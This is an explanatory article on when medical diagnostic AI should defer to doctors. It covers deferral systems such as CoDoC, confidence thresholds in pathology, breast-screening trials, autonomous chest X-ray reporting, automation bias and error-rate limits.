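A low confidence score is a good reason to ask a doctor only if the doctor is likely to do better. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that uses past cases to learn when this is likely. For each of these cases, it needs the diagnostic software's score, the doctor's decision and the true diagnosis. The diagnostic software stays unchanged, which helps when a manufacturer or regulator doesn't allow changes.

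CoDoC estimates how often doctors are right and wrong at each score, and smooths these estimates because cancers are rare. Suppose the diagnostic software treats every score below some cut-off as healthy. For a score $z$ below it, CoDoC asks the doctor if

$$\lambda\, f(z, \text{doctor right} \mid \text{cancer}) > (1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{doctor wrong} \mid \text{healthy}),$$

where $f$ is the estimated frequency and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sensitivity against specificity. The left side is the benefit of finding cancers that the software would miss, and the right side is the cost of the doctor's false alarms. Above the cut-off, the rule compares the doctor's missed cancers with the false alarms that the doctor would avoid.

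For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and one range of scores contains 2% of all cancers and 10% of all healthy women. If doctors find three quarters of those cancers and wrongly recall 5% of those healthy women, they find 1.5% of all cancers and wrongly recall 0.5% of all healthy women, so the doctor should decide. Another range might contain 0.2% of cancers and 40% of healthy women. If doctors find half of those cancers and wrongly recall 2% of those healthy women, the figures are 0.1% and 0.8%, so the software should decide. Like Chow's rule, this method weighs benefits against drawbacks but doesn't cap the number of confident errors.

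Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers review each exam and a third may settle disagreements. At one setting, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% with similar sensitivity, and the number of readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. At another, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0% but specificity fell to 95.1%, so CoDoC found about 14 more cancers and raised about 250 more false alarms. They call the lower specificity "non-inferior" because their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, though a loss that large would have more than doubled the false alarms.

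Deferring to doctors doesn't always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial tools but not of the two best ones. Dvijotham and colleagues then fitted CoDoC directly to the test cases, allowing up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even then, it barely improved on the two best tools, so no rule based only on their confidence scores would have helped much.

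Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The researchers tested CoDoC using past decisions, so the results don't show how doctors would behave if CoDoC chose which cases they reviewed.

### Confident predictions in pathology

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. They ran each small image tile through the network 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and used the spread of the predictions as the tile's uncertainty. Their method discards tiles with uncertainty above one threshold and averages the uncertainty of the rest. If that average is below a second threshold, the method treats the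 prediction for the whole slide as confident. They set both thresholds using only training data.

On slides from other institutions, the standard network was right for 85.3% of patients. The version that estimates its uncertainty was right for 97.5% of the patients who got a confident prediction, a selective risk of 2.5%. Across versions trained on different amounts of data, 66% to 100% of patients got a confident prediction, so the RER was about 1.7% to 2.5%. On a smaller set of 190 cancers from the Mayo Clinic, all confident predictions were right, but with so few cases the true selective risk could still be about 2%.

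Dolezal and colleagues also gave the networks tumours from other organs.

| Tumours outside the lung | Slides | Error rate of the standard network | Coverage with thresholds | RER with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 700 | 1.4% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 23.7% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Neither type | 4,015 | 100% | 21% | 21% |

The thresholds removed most errors on the adenocarcinomas. But the network still gave a confident answer for 862 of the 4,015 tumours for which neither answer could be right. A laboratory would need a separate check that each slide shows one of the two cancers before letting the network settle any case.

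### Software that corrects its own dangerous errors

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, try to correct dangerous errors without sending the cases to a doctor. Their method adds two small models to an image classifier. The first predicts from the class probabilities whether the classifier is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second predicts whether the error confuses benign with malignant. If so, the software replaces a benign diagnosis with the most probable malignant class, or a malignant diagnosis with the most probable benign one.

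They report 34.1% fewer dangerous errors on skin lesions and 12.57% fewer on prostate tissue. Splitting the errors by direction gives a different picture.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign skin lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant skin lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Benign prostate tissue called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant prostate tissue called benign | 136 | 115 |

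For skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the number of missed cancers rose by three. The method reduced missed cancers in the prostate images by 15%, but 115 remained, and no doctor would have checked those cases.

About a third of the skin predictions that the first model flagged as wrong were right. Asking a doctor to check one of these requires an extra reading, but changing the diagnosis can turn a correct result into a missed cancer. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates plan to refer ambiguous cases to a human, which would fit an RER limit better than changing the diagnosis.

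### What trials and hospitals let the software decide

The large breast-screening studies published in 2025 and 2026 kept radiologists in charge. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, the software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This reduced readings by 44%. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. In the 2026 results, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

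The MASAI trial is good evidence for using software to sort cases. It doesn't establish an RER for software that works alone, because a radiologist still read every exam and could catch a cancer that the software had scored low.

Germany's mammography screening programme normally has two radiologists read every exam independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, uses data from 463,094 women to evaluate software that combines normal triage with a safety net, as Leibig and colleagues had proposed. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, so this was not a randomised trial. They also still made the decisions when they used the software.

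Oxipit's chest X-ray software received a European CE mark for reporting autonomously on X-rays without abnormalities. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK, because a human must sign every report. It also cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

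### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

A confident error counts toward the RER only if it contradicts the reference diagnosis. For the Danish X-rays, radiologists made the reference diagnosis from the same images. If a tumour was too faint for them to see, a normal report counted as correct.

In breast screening, the measured share of cancers that radiologists find depends heavily on how researchers look for missed cancers. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found, so by definition two radiologists together found 100% of them. Dvijotham and colleagues counted every cancer confirmed within 39 months of the English exams, and double reading found only 67.6%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, so 67.6% may understate how well the radiologists performed. In one of their American datasets, which counted only cancers confirmed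 within 120 days, a single radiologist found 96.7%.

A hospital that compares software with doctors therefore has to apply the same follow-up period to both. A longer period reveals more of the cancers that both missed, but it delays the result.

The word "normal" also needs a definition. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard, and that a normal X-ray for a young patient may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. Under a strict definition, a classifier makes a confident error when it confidently labels an X-ray with only harmless old scars as normal. If the definition is loose, X-rays with important findings can be counted as normal.

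### Rare diseases inside a low overall rate

An overall error rate can hide errors on rare diseases, just as it can hide errors on pedestrians in driving. If a critical disease appears on one in 10,000 X-rays, a classifier could clear every patient who has it and still meet the 0.01% limit in the earlier X-ray example.

A separate limit for the disease would solve this. But testing a 0.5% limit requires 598 cases, and a hospital would need about 6 million X-rays to find them. Developers can instead collect known cases from many hospitals. Leibig and colleagues included extra cancers in their data and weighted the results to match a normal screening population. The developer should report results on the collected cases separately, because after weighting the disease would again have almost no effect on the overall result.

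Rarity also affects training. Dolezal and colleagues found that when one type of cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data, their model's confident predictions were no better than the standard network's. For diseases with very few examples, it is safer to have the classifier look for any abnormality and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

### How the software changes the doctor's work

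Radiologists who no longer see the easy cases may perform differently on the rest. Nash and colleagues worry that a list of difficult X-rays could cause fatigue and errors, and that radiologists may lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. They suggest taking more frequent breaks and mixing some normal cases back in, but have no data on how large the effect would be.

Evidence also suggests that doctors detect a larger share of disease when it is more common. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had radiologists read the same mammograms in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary screening work and 12% when half the cases in a set were cancers. Removing normal images might therefore help radiologists find disease, although they might also raise more false alarms. The experiment didn't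 test months of reading only hard cases, so it doesn't show whether such work would cause fatigue.

Even a small change in radiologists' sensitivity matters. In the earlier X-ray example, the hospital has about 2,000 critical X-rays a year and permits the classifier to sign off ten of them. If the radiologists' sensitivity on the rest fell by one percentage point, they would miss about 20 more, twice the classifier's allowance. A trial should therefore count the errors of doctors and software together.

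Doctors may also trust the software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

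This is a strong reason to hide the software's opinion until the doctor has decided, as Leibig and colleagues propose for uncertain cases. It also makes a doctor's signature a weaker safeguard. If a radiologist signs prefilled normal reports without examining the images closely, the reports are effectively automatic, and the hospital should apply the RER limit to them.

Counting how often doctors disagree with software doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) reports an average disagreement rate of 6.5% for a chest X-ray aid in actual use. The rate could be low because the software is usually right or because the doctors tend to defer to it. A hospital can distinguish these explanations by having other doctors read a random sample of the X-rays without the software.

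### The doctor's own miss rate as a standard

In the 2023 Danish study, the original radiology reports identified only 72.3% of abnormal X-rays and missed 39 of 597 with critical findings. The tool wrongly signed off one of 617 such X-rays. Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should at least meet the existing standards for people who report chest X-rays. They estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited over 30 days for a report, and long waits can also harm patients. On this view, demanding near-perfect software leaves patients waiting for doctors who make more mistakes.

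But the tool only decides which X-rays a radiologist can skip, so the Danish figures don't show that replacing a radiologist with it would find more disease. Every abnormal X-ray that it doesn't sign off still goes to a radiologist, who may miss the finding. If radiologists found 72.3% of abnormalities regardless of which X-rays they read, the combined system would find 99.1% of 72.3%, or about 71.6%. Automatic sign-off can raise that figure only if radiologists use the saved time to read the remaining X-rays better.

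The extra harm may still be small. The tool signed off ten abnormal X-rays, so it would add at most ten misses to the 299 already in the original reports. It would add fewer if radiologists would also have missed some of the ten, as they missed the rib fracture in the later study.

On the stricter view, equal numbers of misses don't mean equal harm. In the 2024 Danish study, the researchers lowered the tool's sensitivity until it missed 158 remarkable X-rays, as many as the radiologists' reports had missed. One radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the tool or a report. The radiologist graded a miss "critical" if it would have prompted them to call the referring doctor at once, check whether anyone had acted on the finding, or ask for another scan.

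| Severity of the missed finding | Tool | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Significant, would lead to action | 51 | 44 |
| Insignificant | 80 | 100 |

At the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%, the tool made almost twice as many critical misses as they did. It matched their rate of critical misses only at a sensitivity of 95.4%. According to RSNA, Plesner thinks the tool made more critical misses because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the tool doesn't. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to report alone.

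A stricter limit is also reasonable because many hospitals may use the same software. Different radiologists tend to miss different kinds of findings, but a fault in a software update could cause the same miss at every hospital that installs it.

The fairest comparison between the software and radiologists uses only the X-rays that the software would clear without a radiologist. These tend to be easier, so a doctor's average miss rate over all X-rays is too lenient a standard. The hospital should count how many of the software's confident errors a radiologist would have caught. In one Danish case, a radiologist's report led to a CT scan for a 67-year-old woman with a tumour. The tool would also have caught the tumour at 99.0% sensitivity, but at 98.0% it would have missed it and she would not have had that scan.

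To measure this, the hospital can run the software silently while radiologists continue to read every X-ray without seeing its answers. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a similar next step, larger trials in which radiologists still review the automatic reports. The hospital could then set a limit on all critical findings that the software signs off, to protect patients whose disease is hard for everyone to see. It could set a lower limit on those that the radiologists caught, to prevent the software from making care worse than it is now.
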